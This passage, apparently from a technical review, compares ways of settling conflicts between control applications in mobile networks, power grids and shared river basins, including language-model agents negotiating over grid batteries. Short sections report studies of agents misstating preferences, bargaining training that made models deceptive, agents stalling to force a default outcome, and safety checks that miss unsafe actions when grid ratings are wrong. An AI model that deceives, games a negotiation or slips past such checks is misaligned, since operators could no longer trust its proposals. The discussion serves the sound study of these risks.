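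Two separate xApps sometimes outperformed one xApp that controlled everything. They delivered about 16% more video when the phones were moving and traffic was heavy, at a location that was not in the training data. However, the single xApp had different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the work.

One team trained all of these xApps, and the tests used a single base station. The results are good evidence that small design choices redistribute service, but weaker evidence of what happens when xApps from different vendors conflict.

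### Ranking the xApps and undoing mistakes

Remedies for such conflicts differ in how much the operator has to know or build. None of the measurements discussed here comes from a commercial network.

| Remedy | What the operator needs | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, with rollback | A ranking of the xApps | Simulation |
| Digital twin | An accurate model of the network and a rule for choosing | Simulation |
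| Scheduling | A way to switch xApps on and off, and an objective for doing so | Simulation |
| Mediation by a network service | A shared service that can find out what the xApps are trying to do | Testbed |
| Explainable detection | Each xApp's inputs and outputs, and records of normal operation | Simulation |
| Distillation | Recorded decisions from each xApp, and time to train a new model | Simulation |

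Fixed priority is the simplest method. If two xApps set the same parameter, the controller applies the command from the higher-priority xApp and ignores the other. This takes almost no computation and the result is predictable. In terms of the room example, the result is always the end of the Pareto frontier that is best for the higher-priority xApp, even when a compromise would barely reduce its performance. A softer version meets the high-priority goals first, then optimises the others as far as those goals allow.

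Giving one xApp priority over another doesn't stop the phone from bouncing between two cells, because the xApps involved never set the same parameter. Erdol and colleagues write that for such cases the O-RAN Alliance proposes watching the network's performance and undoing an action if performance gets worse afterwards.

Rollback's weakness is that the last action is not necessarily the one at fault. In the handover example, the controller would restore the margin if the second xApp acted last and remove the bonus if the load-balancing xApp did, although the same combination causes the problem each time. Performance may also have dropped because a train full of passengers arrived, in which case the controller undoes a harmless action. Erdol and colleagues also point out that the restored setting was chosen for an earlier state of the network. The Alliance's technical documents provide for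 a conflict manager but, according to Varshney and colleagues, leave the details of building one to future standards.

### Trying the commands on a digital twin

A conflict manager can test competing commands before choosing between them if it has a digital twin, a software model of the network updated with live measurements. The manager holds back the commands, runs each one on the model and compares the predicted results.

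Power control makes a simple example, because transmitting with more power raises the data rate, but by less and less. Suppose a base station can transmit at 1, 3, 7 or 15 watts, and its electronics use 3 watts whatever it does. At a transmit power of *P* watts, let the data rate and the energy efficiency be

$$R=10\log_2(1+P)\ \text{Mbps},\qquad E=\frac{R}{P+3}\ \text{megabits per joule}.$$

One vendor trained an xApp to maximise *R*, and another vendor trained one to maximise *E*. The first xApp sends a command for 15 watts, and the second sends a command for 3 watts. Both commands set the same parameter, so the manager detects a direct conflict and queries the twin.

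| Transmit power | Total power | Data rate | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W | 4 W | 10 Mbps | 2.50 |
| 3 W (efficiency xApp) | 6 W | 20 Mbps | 3.33 |
| 7 W | 10 W | 30 Mbps | 3.00 |
| 15 W (data-rate xApp) | 18 W | 40 Mbps | 2.22 |

The twin supplies these figures but does not determine which row is best. If the operator's rule is to pick the most efficient command that provides at least 25 Mbps, the manager has to choose 15 watts, because the other command provides only 20 Mbps. A setting of 7 watts, which neither xApp proposed, would also meet the requirement and would use 8 watts less.

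Bargaining rules have the same limitation. If the disagreement point is what each xApp gets when the other's command wins (20 Mbps for the data-rate xApp and an efficiency of 2.22 for the efficiency xApp), then one xApp gains nothing under either command. The product of the gains is zero both times, so the Nash bargaining solution can't separate the two commands. At the intermediate setting of 7 watts, the product is 10 × 0.78 = 7.8. A manager can find such a compromise, instead of only picking one of the commands it receives, if it also tests the settings between them.

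Researchers tested a conflict manager on power control over several channels, with various rules for choosing, and reported significant energy savings compared with leaving the xApps unmanaged. Such savings are hard to judge without knowing the data rate. In the example, always following the efficiency xApp would cut total power by two-thirds but also halve the data rate.

The twin also has to be accurate. More power in one cell causes more interference in neighbouring cells, so a twin that models only that cell would favour the data-rate xApp too often. And since xApps act within a second or less, there is little time to test many combinations.

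### Deciding which xApps run

An operator can also decide which xApps should run at all, rather than intervene in individual commands. Cinemre and colleagues propose a scheduler that makes this decision for xApps that arrive already trained. Two xApps may clash only in some conditions, so the operator does not have to give up either one permanently.

A scheduler could run the two handover xApps at different times, with load balancing in the evening, when cell A is crowded, and the other xApp at rush hour, when many phones are on the move. The network would then go without load balancing at rush hour, which may be acceptable. But pausing an xApp does not undo its changes. If the load-balancing xApp stops while the bonus is still 5 decibels, and the other xApp then lowers the margin to 1 decibel, the ping-pong starts even though the two never ran at the same time. The scheduler would also have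 to reset the bonus.

If the scheduler learns how to make its decisions, it needs its own reward function, as Arbi-Q did in the grid world with the rabbit and the wolf. The operator still has to decide how many dropped calls to accept in exchange for a less crowded cell, a trade-off that would otherwise be a by-product of the two vendors' training.

Mediation keeps both xApps running. Rahman, Duque and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Conflict Mitigation of xApps and Interoperability of O-RAN Components*, using a distributed Open RAN testbed with one xApp that saves energy and one that maximises throughput, the amount of data delivered. Their framework, ORIGAMI, gives network functions a common way to offer services to one another. The conflict manager uses these services to detect in real time that the two objectives clash, then prioritises the network's critical requirements. Rahman and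 colleagues report that the network remained stable and used its resources efficiently, and that high-priority services still met their targets.

This is the only test in the table run on a physical testbed, and its two xApps have plainly opposed goals. But the emphasis on high-priority services suggests that the mediation still relies on priority, ranking services instead of xApps. An operator would next want to know how much the lower-priority users lost. Mediation also depends on learning each xApp's purpose. If vendors won't reveal that, the xApps would have to negotiate without disclosing their aims, as some software agents on power grids do.

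### Finding a conflict from the outside

Varshney and colleagues assume that the operator cannot look inside the xApps, so their method, XAI4C, uses only inputs and outputs. When a performance measurement falls below its target, XAI4C checks whether the cause is the xApps or something outside the network's control, such as a weaker radio signal.

To answer it, XAI4C uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP borrows from game theory a way of dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For each input *f*, the method compares the contribution *x* in the present condition *s* with the contribution in a similar but trouble-free past condition *ŝ*:

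$$S_d=|x(s,f)-x(\hat s,f)|.$$

If the capacity limit usually contributes 0.3 to the output and now contributes 1.1, its distance is 0.8. Varshney and colleagues trained a classifier on such distances to detect whether the cause is a conflict. If it is, the system adjusts the setting with the largest distance, or several if more than one stands out.

The simulation has three xApps. The first, which is learned, divides capacity between fast downloads and urgent traffic. The second saves energy by limiting total capacity to what it predicts is necessary for 1.2 times the average load. The third limits how densely the base station packs data into the signal, depending on the available computing power. A higher layer of control allows for 1.6 times the average load. If the average load is 20 blocks of capacity, the energy saver provides 24 and the higher layer would provide 32, so a burst that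 needs 30 gets through only under the higher limit. The energy saver works as intended but causes the first xApp to miss its target.

In the example that Varshney and colleagues show, download speeds stayed close to demand or above it with XAI4C switched on, and often dropped sharply without it. Detection was much less impressive, because the classifier was right only 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Varshney and colleagues report a 30% improvement in accuracy over a method based on PACIFISTA. If that is a relative improvement, the benchmark was right about 47% of the time, no better than guessing. PACIFISTA was also designed for use before deployment rather than during operation.

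They also report that XAI4C detects a conflict 41% sooner, because it needs measurements from 10 time steps instead of 17. Each step lasts one millisecond, so this saves 7 milliseconds. Computing the SHAP values for 10 samples takes 330 milliseconds, which still fits within the one-second loop but affects detection time far more than the number of measurements does.

The remedy also favors performance over energy savings. To restore performance, the system raises the limits that the energy saver and the third xApp had set. Varshney and colleagues measure success by download speed and delay, and don't count the electricity that the energy saver would have saved.

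### Merging several xApps into one

Distillation removes the conflict between programs by replacing them with a single one. It is named after a technique for training one neural network, the student, to imitate others, the teachers. Erdol and colleagues simulated several base stations and moving users in an area of 250 by 250 metres. One xApp controlled handovers and capacity allocation, and another controlled handovers and transmit power. The xApps conflicted directly over handovers and indirectly through capacity and power, which both affect a user's data rate.

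The vendors train their xApps separately. The operator then runs each xApp alone on the operator's network and records what the xApp observes and decides. A student network learns from these records to control handovers, capacity and power, and the operator deploys it in place of the two xApps. The operator does not need to see the xApps' code or know how the vendors trained them, though the version that Erdol and colleagues tested uses the xApps' action values as well as their final choices.

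The student learns by reducing the difference between its own preferences and the teacher's. Softmax, a formula that turns action values into probabilities, gives the teacher's preference for action *a* as

$$p_a=\frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{q_{a'}/\tau}},$$

where $q_a$ is the teacher's value for the action and τ, the temperature, was 20. Training then minimises $\sum_a p_a\ln(p_a/s_a)$, where $s_a$ is the student's own probability for the action. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

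Erdol and colleagues compared the student with two alternatives. In one, the xApps were trained separately and then deployed together. In the other, called team learning, each xApp received information about the other's actions during training. Both alternatives used the O-RAN Alliance's procedure of ignoring one command in a direct conflict and rolling back actions that made things worse. Erdol and colleagues measured the share of 50,000 time steps in which the network failed to provide a given data rate.

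The claim of up to six times fewer outages comes from one comparison, at a required rate of 10 Mbps, where the student had one-sixth as many outages as team learning (83.3% fewer). At 50 Mbps, it had 33.3% fewer than the separately trained xApps. In both cases, the baseline is a pair of xApps that a crude procedure keeps interrupting. The paper does not compare the student with a single controller trained from the start on all three tasks, which would be a fairer baseline.

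The experiment is also not a clear test of opposed goals. Erdol and colleagues describe a single reward for all the xApps, the sum of the logarithms of the users' data rates,

$$\sum_i\log r_i,$$

which favours raising a slow user's rate over raising a fast one's by the same amount. The xApps were therefore pursuing the same aim with different controls, and the conflict between them was apparent rather than real.

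The student probably removes only part of it. It learns to allocate capacity from one teacher and to set power from another. Neither teacher controlled both, so copying them does not teach the student how the two settings interact. Most of the improvement may therefore come from ending the rollbacks and the disputes over handovers.

If the vendors had used different rewards, the student would need some way to settle disagreements over handovers, and imitation alone would favour the teacher whose reward had the larger scale. Suppose one teacher values cell A 4 points above cell B and the other values B 4 points above A. At a temperature of 20, each gives its preferred cell a probability of 0.55. A student that learns equally from both does best by averaging these probabilities, which gives A and B 0.5 each. If the second teacher's reward is multiplied by ten, its values differ by 40 points,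 its probability for B rises to 0.88, and the average for B becomes 0.67. The student would then send the phone to cell B because the second vendor measured reward in smaller units.

An operator could correct for this by first rescaling each teacher's values, as Tsampazi and colleagues did with their measurements. It would also have to repeat the distillation whenever a vendor updated an xApp, and Varshney and colleagues consider that the method needs too many computing resources to scale well. The operator would end up with one program instead of several and lose some of the freedom to mix vendors that Open RAN was meant to provide.

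## Software agents that compete for the same equipment on a power grid

Electricity companies also buy control applications from different vendors, and two applications can send opposite commands to the same battery, as two xApps can to the same base station. A bad combination of settings can overload a line or black out a district. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have worked on this problem for several years, and in 2026 they had language models negotiate on the applications' behalf.

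### Three applications, one battery

A distribution grid delivers electricity from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses. Its operator can adjust switches, voltage regulators, capacitors, generators, batteries and some customers' demand, according to *From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops* (Reiman and Mukherjee, 2026). The operator must use these to keep the voltage within limits and the lines below their maximum load.

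Suppose electricity becomes expensive at seven in the evening. An application that minimises cost will discharge a battery so that the company buys less power, while one that builds up reserves for an outage will charge it. A third application saves energy by keeping customers' voltage near the bottom of the permitted range. It may also charge the battery, because charging lowers the voltage nearby.

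If nobody intervenes, the battery follows whichever command arrived last, and it may switch back and forth all evening. Priority rules like those for xApps would prevent this, but they leave little room for compromise. A company that owns all three applications could decide how much reserve to give up for an evening's savings. But vendors may keep their applications' objectives secret, so the company may not know what it is trading off.

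### Two negotiators with private aims

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, attached a language-model agent to each of two applications, one for cost and one for resilience. Both agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Leaving out the sums over individual devices, the applications minimise

$$J_{\text{cost}}=-\lambda(P_D+P_S+P_B)+c\,P_D+\bar\lambda P_B,\qquad J_{\text{res}}=P_D+P_B.$$

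$P_D$, $P_S$ and $P_B$ are the power from diesel generators, solar panels and batteries, with $P_B$ negative when the batteries are charging. λ is the current price of grid electricity, $\bar\lambda$ is its average price and *c* is the cost of diesel power. An extra kilowatt-hour from a battery therefore saves the cost agent $\lambda-\bar\lambda$, and one from diesel saves it $\lambda-c$. The resilience agent counts either one as the same loss of reserves.

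The test grid was a modified version of the IEEE 123-bus system, a standard model of a distribution network. It had three solar units, two diesel generators of 300 kW each, and two batteries with a combined power of 337.5 kW. The agents did not conflict over solar power, but the cost agent favored running both generators and both batteries at full output, while the resilience agent favored keeping the generators off and charging the batteries at full power.

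All the trials used the 19th hour of one synthetic day, because the applications conflicted over both kinds of equipment then. The researchers also had to start the batteries half full, because the resilience application would otherwise have filled them hours earlier and made no further requests.

Neither agent has to disclose its cost function or its private operating limits. Each reply contains private reasoning and a public message with proposed settings. An agent's proposals still reveal a lot about its priorities. In a sample exchange, the cost agent lowered its request for each generator from 300 to 168 kW but kept one battery at its full 150 kW and cut the other only from 187.5 to 165 kW, which showed that the batteries mattered more to it.

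An agent first runs its application's optimiser and proposes the resulting settings. When it receives a counter-offer or a compromise, it chooses a flexibility value between 0 and 1. A second optimiser then finds the proposal that moves the required distance towards the compromise with the least loss to the agent. The agent can try up to five flexibility values before it replies.

Poudel and colleagues tested this process in three forms, with a limit of ten rounds. In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchange offers directly. In mediation, a third language-model agent suggests compromises. In the procedural form, a fixed formula replaces the mediator.

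### Influence in return for flexibility

The procedural formula takes a weighted average of the proposals in each round:

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}},\qquad w_{i,k}=\frac{d(x_{i,0},\,c_{k-1})}{d(x_{i,k},\,c_{k-1})}.$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is agent *i*'s proposal in round *k*, $c_{k-1}$ is the previous average and *d* is the distance between two sets of settings. All weights start at 1. An agent that halves its distance from the average doubles its weight. Reiman, Sadnan and colleagues developed the idea for conventional software in *Game Theoretic Orchestration for Cooperation among Power Distribution System Applications* (2024).

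Suppose the cost agent requests 200 kW of diesel power and 100 kW from a battery, while the resilience agent requests no diesel and 100 kW of battery charging. The first average is 100 kW of diesel and an idle battery. The cost agent then lowers only its diesel request, to 100 kW, and the resilience agent changes nothing. The cost agent's distance from the first average falls from 141 to 100, so its weight rises to 1.41. The new average is 59 kW of diesel and 17 kW of battery discharge.

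The resilience agent gains because the total drain on reserves falls from 100 to 76 kW. The cost agent also gains if a kilowatt from the battery saves it at least 2.4 times as much as one from diesel. Such a trade needs at least two devices. If the agents disagreed only about the battery, the extra weight would cancel the flexible agent's concession, and the average would stay at the midpoint.

### What the agents settled on

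Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each form. They scored the outcomes from 0 (worst for an agent) to 1 (best) and used the midpoint of the opening requests as a baseline.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of opening requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Most settlements followed the pattern of the small example. In one bilateral trial, the agents agreed after five rounds to run no diesel and discharge the batteries at 99 and 136 kW. Together, these drain reserves by 235 kW, compared with 300 kW at the midpoint. An hour at that rate would use about a sixth of the energy in the half-full batteries.

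The bilateral outcomes lay on the Pareto frontier, which the researchers calculated centrally, but varied widely even though the agents faced the same situation every time. The two more structured forms gave steadier results that fell short of the frontier. Poudel and colleagues also judged these forms fairer because the two sides shared the compromise more evenly in individual trials. Mediation looks less favorable on average, since it left the cost agent almost exactly where the midpoint would have.

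The experiment provides little evidence about other hours, larger groups of agents or other language models. It also lacks an easy comparison with ordinary software that uses a fixed flexibility, such as 0.3, in every round. The optimisers already calculated each proposal, so the language model's numerical contribution was mostly choosing the flexibility value.

### Settling the same disputes without a language model

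Reiman, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe PNNL's earlier trials of rules, incentives and central optimisation side by side in *Application Deconfliction Characterization and Alternatives Analysis*. They warn that the demonstrations used different set-ups, so the scores cannot be used to rank the methods.

The rules-based method simulates the power flow for combinations of settings between the lowest and highest requests for each device, and discards any that break a limit on voltage or load. It also limits wear, for example by allowing a voltage regulator six adjustments an hour, or about a million in twenty years. It then picks the remaining combination that best fits the operator's ranking of profit, losses, emissions and reserves. The applications only have to disclose the settings they request.

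In the incentive method, a mediator first suggests the midpoint. If the applications refuse, it penalises requests far from that point or offers compensation for accepting it. Reiman and colleagues tried this with a resilience application and one that reduces imports of grid power. The applications' average score was 0.43 when both cooperated and 0.29 when neither did. But the resilience application scored 0.35 when it cooperated and 0.54 when it refused while the other cooperated, so a vendor who saw those figures would have a reason to build an application that refuses.

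Central optimisation combines the applications' objectives, so each application has to disclose its own. The PNNL team put both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave each a weight of 0.5. The batteries then behaved almost as if the import-reducing application had sole control. They had to stay between 20% and 90% full, so favouring resilience could add little to the combined score. When the team lowered the import-reducing application's weight to 0.25, the resilience application dominated. The common scale removed the problem of different units seen in the room with two controllers, but equal weights still did not give the applications equal influence.

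A newer PNNL method takes one round and works without the applications' objectives. Each application submits a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the change it requests for each device. The mediator scales the lists to equal magnitude, adds them up and finds the feasible settings that best match the total. Reiman and Mukherjee report an average success of 95.4% in a simulation with three applications, compared with 89.1% for the best fixed division of devices. The reserve and voltage applications improved, while the cost application fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.9%.

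*A Composable Method for Real-Time Control of Active Distribution Networks* (2014) sets a stricter safety requirement. Each device reports a cost function and how far its output might deviate from its instructions. The controller then chooses only settings that would keep the grid within limits for every such deviation.

| Method | What the applications or devices reveal | Does it guarantee a feasible action? |
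|---|---|---|
| Rules with power-flow checks | Requested settings | Only if at least one combination passes |
| Incentives from a mediator | Requests, revised over several rounds | No |
| Central optimisation | Objectives, and constraints if the operator lacks them | Yes, if the grid model is accurate and the solver finds a solution in time |
| Weighted average | Requests, revised over several rounds | Only in simple cases |
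| One list of preferences | Direction and strength of each preference | Yes, if the mediator knows all the limits |
| Cost functions with stated deviations | Costs and possible deviations | Yes, if the grid model and the stated deviations are right |
| Language-model negotiation | Proposals and messages | No |

Averaging is safe in the simplified grid model that Poudel and colleagues used, because any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. This no longer holds when the plans include switches, which must be either open or closed. Suppose one application's plan supplies a street from the north, with the southern switch open, and another's does the reverse. Neither switch can be set halfway, and rounding each one separately might leave the street without power.

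### A language model beside an optimiser

The main argument for language models is that they could make integration easier. Poudel and colleagues argue that applications with incompatible interfaces can negotiate in ordinary language, that an operator can change the agents' behaviour by editing their instructions, and that the agents can handle decisions that are hard to express as numbers. These advantages are plausible for a company with software from many vendors, but the experiment tested none of them, since both agents used the same numerical format. Privacy is not a new advantage, because PNNL's earlier weighted average also left objectives undisclosed.

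Negotiation also does not require a language model. In *EnergyTwin* (2025), a simulated small grid, a central agent plans with an optimiser and then invites offers from batteries and outside suppliers.

When agents are controlled by written instructions, the order of those instructions can change their priorities. An optimiser with a hard constraint does not have this problem. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four language-model agents on studies of what happens when equipment fails. The agents put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt listed cost first. An engineer would have known that an infeasible case can mean a blackout, which is far worse than a higher bill. One of the agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to identify any equipment failure that left the grid without a feasible solution.

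Some designers therefore give the language model less direct control over the equipment. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) treats the model as a coordinator for household appliances and examines when its choices need an independent check before a device acts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), the model suggests which lines to switch off as a wildfire precaution, and ordinary grid software checks the suggestion. Exact optimisation can be slow, so a quick first guess may help when time is short.

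### Asking for more than one wants

When requests are simply averaged, an agent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the cost application would do best if a battery discharged at 50 kW, and the reserve application would do best if it charged at 100 kW. If both request those rates, the average is 25 kW of charging. If the cost application requests 200 kW of discharge instead, the average becomes 50 kW of discharge, which is its preferred rate. The agents in the PNNL experiment could do little to exaggerate their opening requests, which were already at the equipment's limits. Poudel and colleagues report no trial in which an agent misrepresented its aims.

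For a single setting, taking the median of the requests removes the incentive to exaggerate. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes this result, due to Moulin (1980), which applies when each participant has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. With two applications, the operator adds a fixed value of its own, such as zero, and uses the middle of the three. In the battery example, the median is zero whether the cost application asks for 50 kW or 200 kW. However, when the two applications want opposite things, the operator's fixed value decides the outcome. Taking a separate median for each device would also rule out swaps of diesel for battery power.

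The method with one list of preferences stops an application from gaining influence by multiplying all its numbers by ten, but not from misstating its priorities. Suppose the cost application wants two devices on and values them at 3 and 4, while the reserve application wants both off and values them at 5 and 6. The method scales each list to length 1, giving (0.60, 0.80) and (0.64, 0.77). The reserve application wins the first device, worth 5 to it, and loses the second. If it claims values of 3 and 5, its list becomes (0.51, 0.86), and it wins the second device instead, worth 6, while the value the cost application gets falls from 4 to 3. Reiman and Mukherjee acknowledge that an application might gain an unfair advantage by working out the others' priorities.

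Agents are not always honest, even when the rules make honesty the best policy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction with such rules 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials. Despite these small errors, the right bidder won every time. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models often reported their preferences honestly, and did so more often than people in comparable experiments, but the rules that make honesty optimal did not always produce the highest rate of honest reports.

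Training can instead make agents deceptive. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded language models for their bargaining gains had this effect under several training set-ups. A grid agent trained to win negotiations would probably become deceptive too. The paper also cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) that limits what better rules can achieve. When buyer and seller both have private information, no mechanism can in general make honesty optimal, keep both willing to take part and always produce an efficient trade, all at once.

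An agent can also be too easy to persuade. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making deals in 13 negotiations, although it knew its own costs or valuation, and a safeguard blocked them all. On a grid, the equivalent safeguard would compare each settlement with what the application would get without an agreement.

### When time runs out

The rules-based method took between 0.14 and 1.22 seconds on average, depending on how it divided the grid, and the PNNL team gave its central optimiser a limit of 8 seconds. Poudel and colleagues give no times for their negotiations. If a round took 20 seconds, five rounds would take 100 seconds and ten would take 200. That would be fast enough for a schedule that is replanned every 15 minutes, but too slow for a short circuit, which protective equipment has to isolate within a fraction of a second.

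Operators should also allow for more negotiation rounds than theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining between buyers and sellers in a supply chain and found that language models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 at the theoretical equilibrium. An operator could apply each interim proposal instead of waiting for the negotiation to end. Reiman and colleagues tried this with their incentive method and got similar results overall, but the equipment's settings fluctuated more.

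In one procedural trial, the language-model agents failed to agree within ten rounds, so the last weighted average took effect by default. The resilience agent had cut its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. Poudel and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 trials ended this way, or what the default would be in bilateral negotiation. The instructions they print for the cost agent include a different threat, which is that an agent without a deal after ten rounds will be left out in future. An agent that believes this may concede more than one that knows its last offer will still count.

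The default that applies when agents fail to agree, called the disagreement point, can favour one side. The rules-based method keeps the current settings if no combination passes its checks. If a negotiation used the same default and the batteries were already charging, the resilience agent could keep them charging, its preferred outcome, by stalling.

When there are several owners, the default depends on who controls what. Reiman and Mukherjee describe a company that runs many small generators on a grid whose operator can disconnect them in an emergency. The operator sends the company a limit on output. The company can ignore the limit, but its best strategy is to comply, because the operator will otherwise disconnect its generators.

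### Checking the agreement against the grid

Two agents can agree on a plan that overloads a line, because the line's limit may not be among either agent's goals. In the PNNL experiment, the optimiser restricted each agent's proposals to feasible settings, but Poudel and colleagues report no separate power-flow check of the final agreement. The platform Reiman and Mukherjee describe includes a validation step before any command reaches a device. *Grid-Agent* (2025), another system built on language models, tests its plans in a simulation first and reverses them if they fail.

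Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a check that simulates each proposed action on a model of the grid and blocks it if it would cut off part of the network or exceed a limit. On a small 14-bus grid, 95% of the checks took less than half a millisecond. The check blocked all 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks, but this mainly shows that the program worked as written, because the same grid model determined which actions counted as unsafe. A random generator produced the actions, so the test does not measure how often a language model would propose unsafe ones.

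Errors in the grid model's line capacities matter much more than errors in the measured loads. When Rafy made the lines' real capacity 20% lower than the model assumed, the check let through 30% of the unsafe actions. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, it let through 5.6%. If the model gives a line a capacity of 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, a plan that sends 90 MW through it passes the check. Checking against 80% of the stated capacity would catch this mistake, but it would also block some harmless plans on lines whose ratings are correct.

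A blocked plan also needs a safe replacement. The operator can keep the current settings, but these may also overload the line if demand has risen since the operator chose them. In that case, the operator needs a backup plan that has passed the same check, or a person with the authority to reduce the load.

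## Reservoirs on one river with different operators

A grid company has authority over every application on its network, even if it bought them from different vendors. But dams on the same river often belong to different companies, provinces or countries, and nobody may have the authority to set a common reward or rank the operators' goals. Downstream operators also depend on upstream ones, but not the reverse, because the upstream operator decides when water leaves its reservoir and those below can use only what arrives.

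### Water at the wrong time of year

The volume of water in a reservoir follows a simple balance:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+q_{t+1}-r_{t+1}.$$

Here $v_t$ is the volume stored at step *t*, $q_{t+1}$ is the inflow after losses such as evaporation, and $r_{t+1}$ is the release. The release from one dam becomes part of the inflow to the next.

An operator that sells electricity earns the most by releasing water when prices are high. It also has a reason to keep the reservoir full, because water that falls further produces more energy. Farmers downstream need water in the growing season, whatever electricity costs, and a city needs some every day. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (Fu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high water level helps with power generation and drought but raises the risk of flooding after sudden rain.

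Suppose a dam's operator earns $40 million a year by releasing most of the water in winter, when electricity is most expensive. A farming district downstream then earns $20 million, and a city further down gains $10 million from its water supply. If the operator held more water back for the summer, its income would fall to $30 million, but the district would earn $45 million and the city would gain $25 million. The total would rise from $70 million to $100 million, but the operator has no reason to change because it would lose $10 million.

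The district and the city can't send water back upstream, so they can't undo the dam operator's work the way the two controllers in the room could undo each other's. The operators therefore don't oscillate or block each other. The dam's operator follows its own best plan, the others adapt to it, and no one earns the extra $30 million a year.

In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic and Sequential Watershed Management*, Verma and Dhar (2023) build this order into a simulated basin with a dam, a city, two farms and two ecosystems. The learning agents exchange messages, then act in turn from upstream to downstream, each choosing what share of the water reaching it to take or release. Each agent has its own reward for using water, but all of them lose reward when any of the four falls short of its minimum. An upstream agent therefore has a reason to leave enough for the farms.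 A real upstream operator faces no such penalty unless a law or contract imposes one.

### What information alone achieves on the Zambezi

Exchanging information was enough to stop the oscillation on the IBM server, and it removed most of the excess cost in the plant with two reactors. *Assessing the value of cooperation and information exchange* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2013) estimated what information exchange would achieve on the Zambezi, whose basin eight African countries share.

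The model covers four large reservoirs with three groups of operators. Zambia runs Itezhitezhi and Kafue Gorge on a tributary, and Zambia and Zimbabwe jointly run Kariba on the main river. Mozambique runs Cahora Bassa, downstream of the others. The upstream operators maximise only their own hydropower. Mozambique also wants to protect the wetlands in the river's delta, which need a flow of 7,000 cubic metres per second in February and March.

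Each group uses model predictive control, planning three months ahead and revising the plan every month. Without information exchange, Mozambique treats the water arriving from upstream as a random inflow. When information is exchanged, Mozambique knows the upstream operators' objectives and river data, so it can predict their releases by running their optimisation itself. The upstream operators behave the same way in both cases. In a third arrangement, a single planner controls every dam for the benefit of the whole basin.

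*Agent–based water resources management in complex decision–making contexts* (Giuliani, 2013), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports results for simulations with inflows from 1974 to 1980. Each row below shows one compromise between the objectives, with electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

| Arrangement | Kafue Gorge | Kariba | Cahora Bassa | Shortfall in the delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
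| No information exchange | 7.67 | 10.45 | 14.56 | 2,178 m³/s |
| Information exchange | 7.67 | 10.45 | 14.40 | 1,916 m³/s |
| One planner for all dams | 7.63 | 8.51 | 16.42 | 1,689 m³/s |

Giuliani estimates that information exchange is worth $15.7 million a year and full cooperation a further $28.2 million. Both figures are small differences between totals of about $2.4 billion, so they are sensitive to the model. When he used a calibration closer to the dams' historical output, the value of full cooperation roughly doubled to $58.4 million, while the value of information barely changed.

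The figures also depend on the price of water in the delta. Electricity output falls slightly with information exchange, by 0.16 TWh, or about $13 million at Giuliani's price of $80 per megawatt-hour. The benefit comes from the smaller shortfall, which he values at about $108,000 a year per cubic metre per second. He derived that price from the electricity revenue a central planner would give up to reduce the shortfall, so it measures the cost of supplying the water, not the value of the wetlands. At the lowest wetland value he cites, about $17,000, the second row of the table would be worth some $8 million less than the first. Mozambique could then use the same information to pick a plan with more electricity, but the gain would be smaller. Information exchange would raise output at Cahora Bassa by just 0.27% if Mozambique cared only about electricity, and would shrink the shortfall by 12%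 if it cared only about the delta.

Information exchange is easy for upstream operators to accept because they don't have to change their releases. But upstream countries gain nothing from it, and Giuliani notes that they tend to restrict access to their data. He expects the value of the exchange to decline as the downstream operator gathers its own records and gets better at forecasting the inflow.

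Full cooperation is much harder to accept. Kariba would lose 1.94 TWh a year, nearly a fifth of its output, and Cahora Bassa would gain 2.02 TWh. At Giuliani's prices, the upstream operators would lose about $158 million a year compared with information exchange alone, while Mozambique would gain about $162 million in electricity and $25 million in the delta. To make the upstream operators no worse off, Mozambique would have to pay them almost all of its extra electricity revenue, and most of what it kept would be improved wetlands rather than money. The payments would be more than five times the net gain from full cooperation.

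### One planner's frontier for the Nile

Multi-objective learning methods search for many policies at once, each with a different trade-off, to approximate the Pareto frontier, so the relative value of each goal doesn't have to be set in advance. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues tested such methods on a model of the Nile in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025). In *MORL4Water* (2026), they repeated the comparison with longer training and a second river.

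The model sets monthly releases for 20 years at four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires, Sennar and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. It has four objectives.

| Country | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Produce as much hydropower as possible at the Renaissance Dam |
| Sudan | Keep the shortage of irrigation water small |
| Egypt | Keep the shortage of irrigation water small |
| Egypt | Keep the High Aswan Dam above the minimum level for generating power in as many months as possible |

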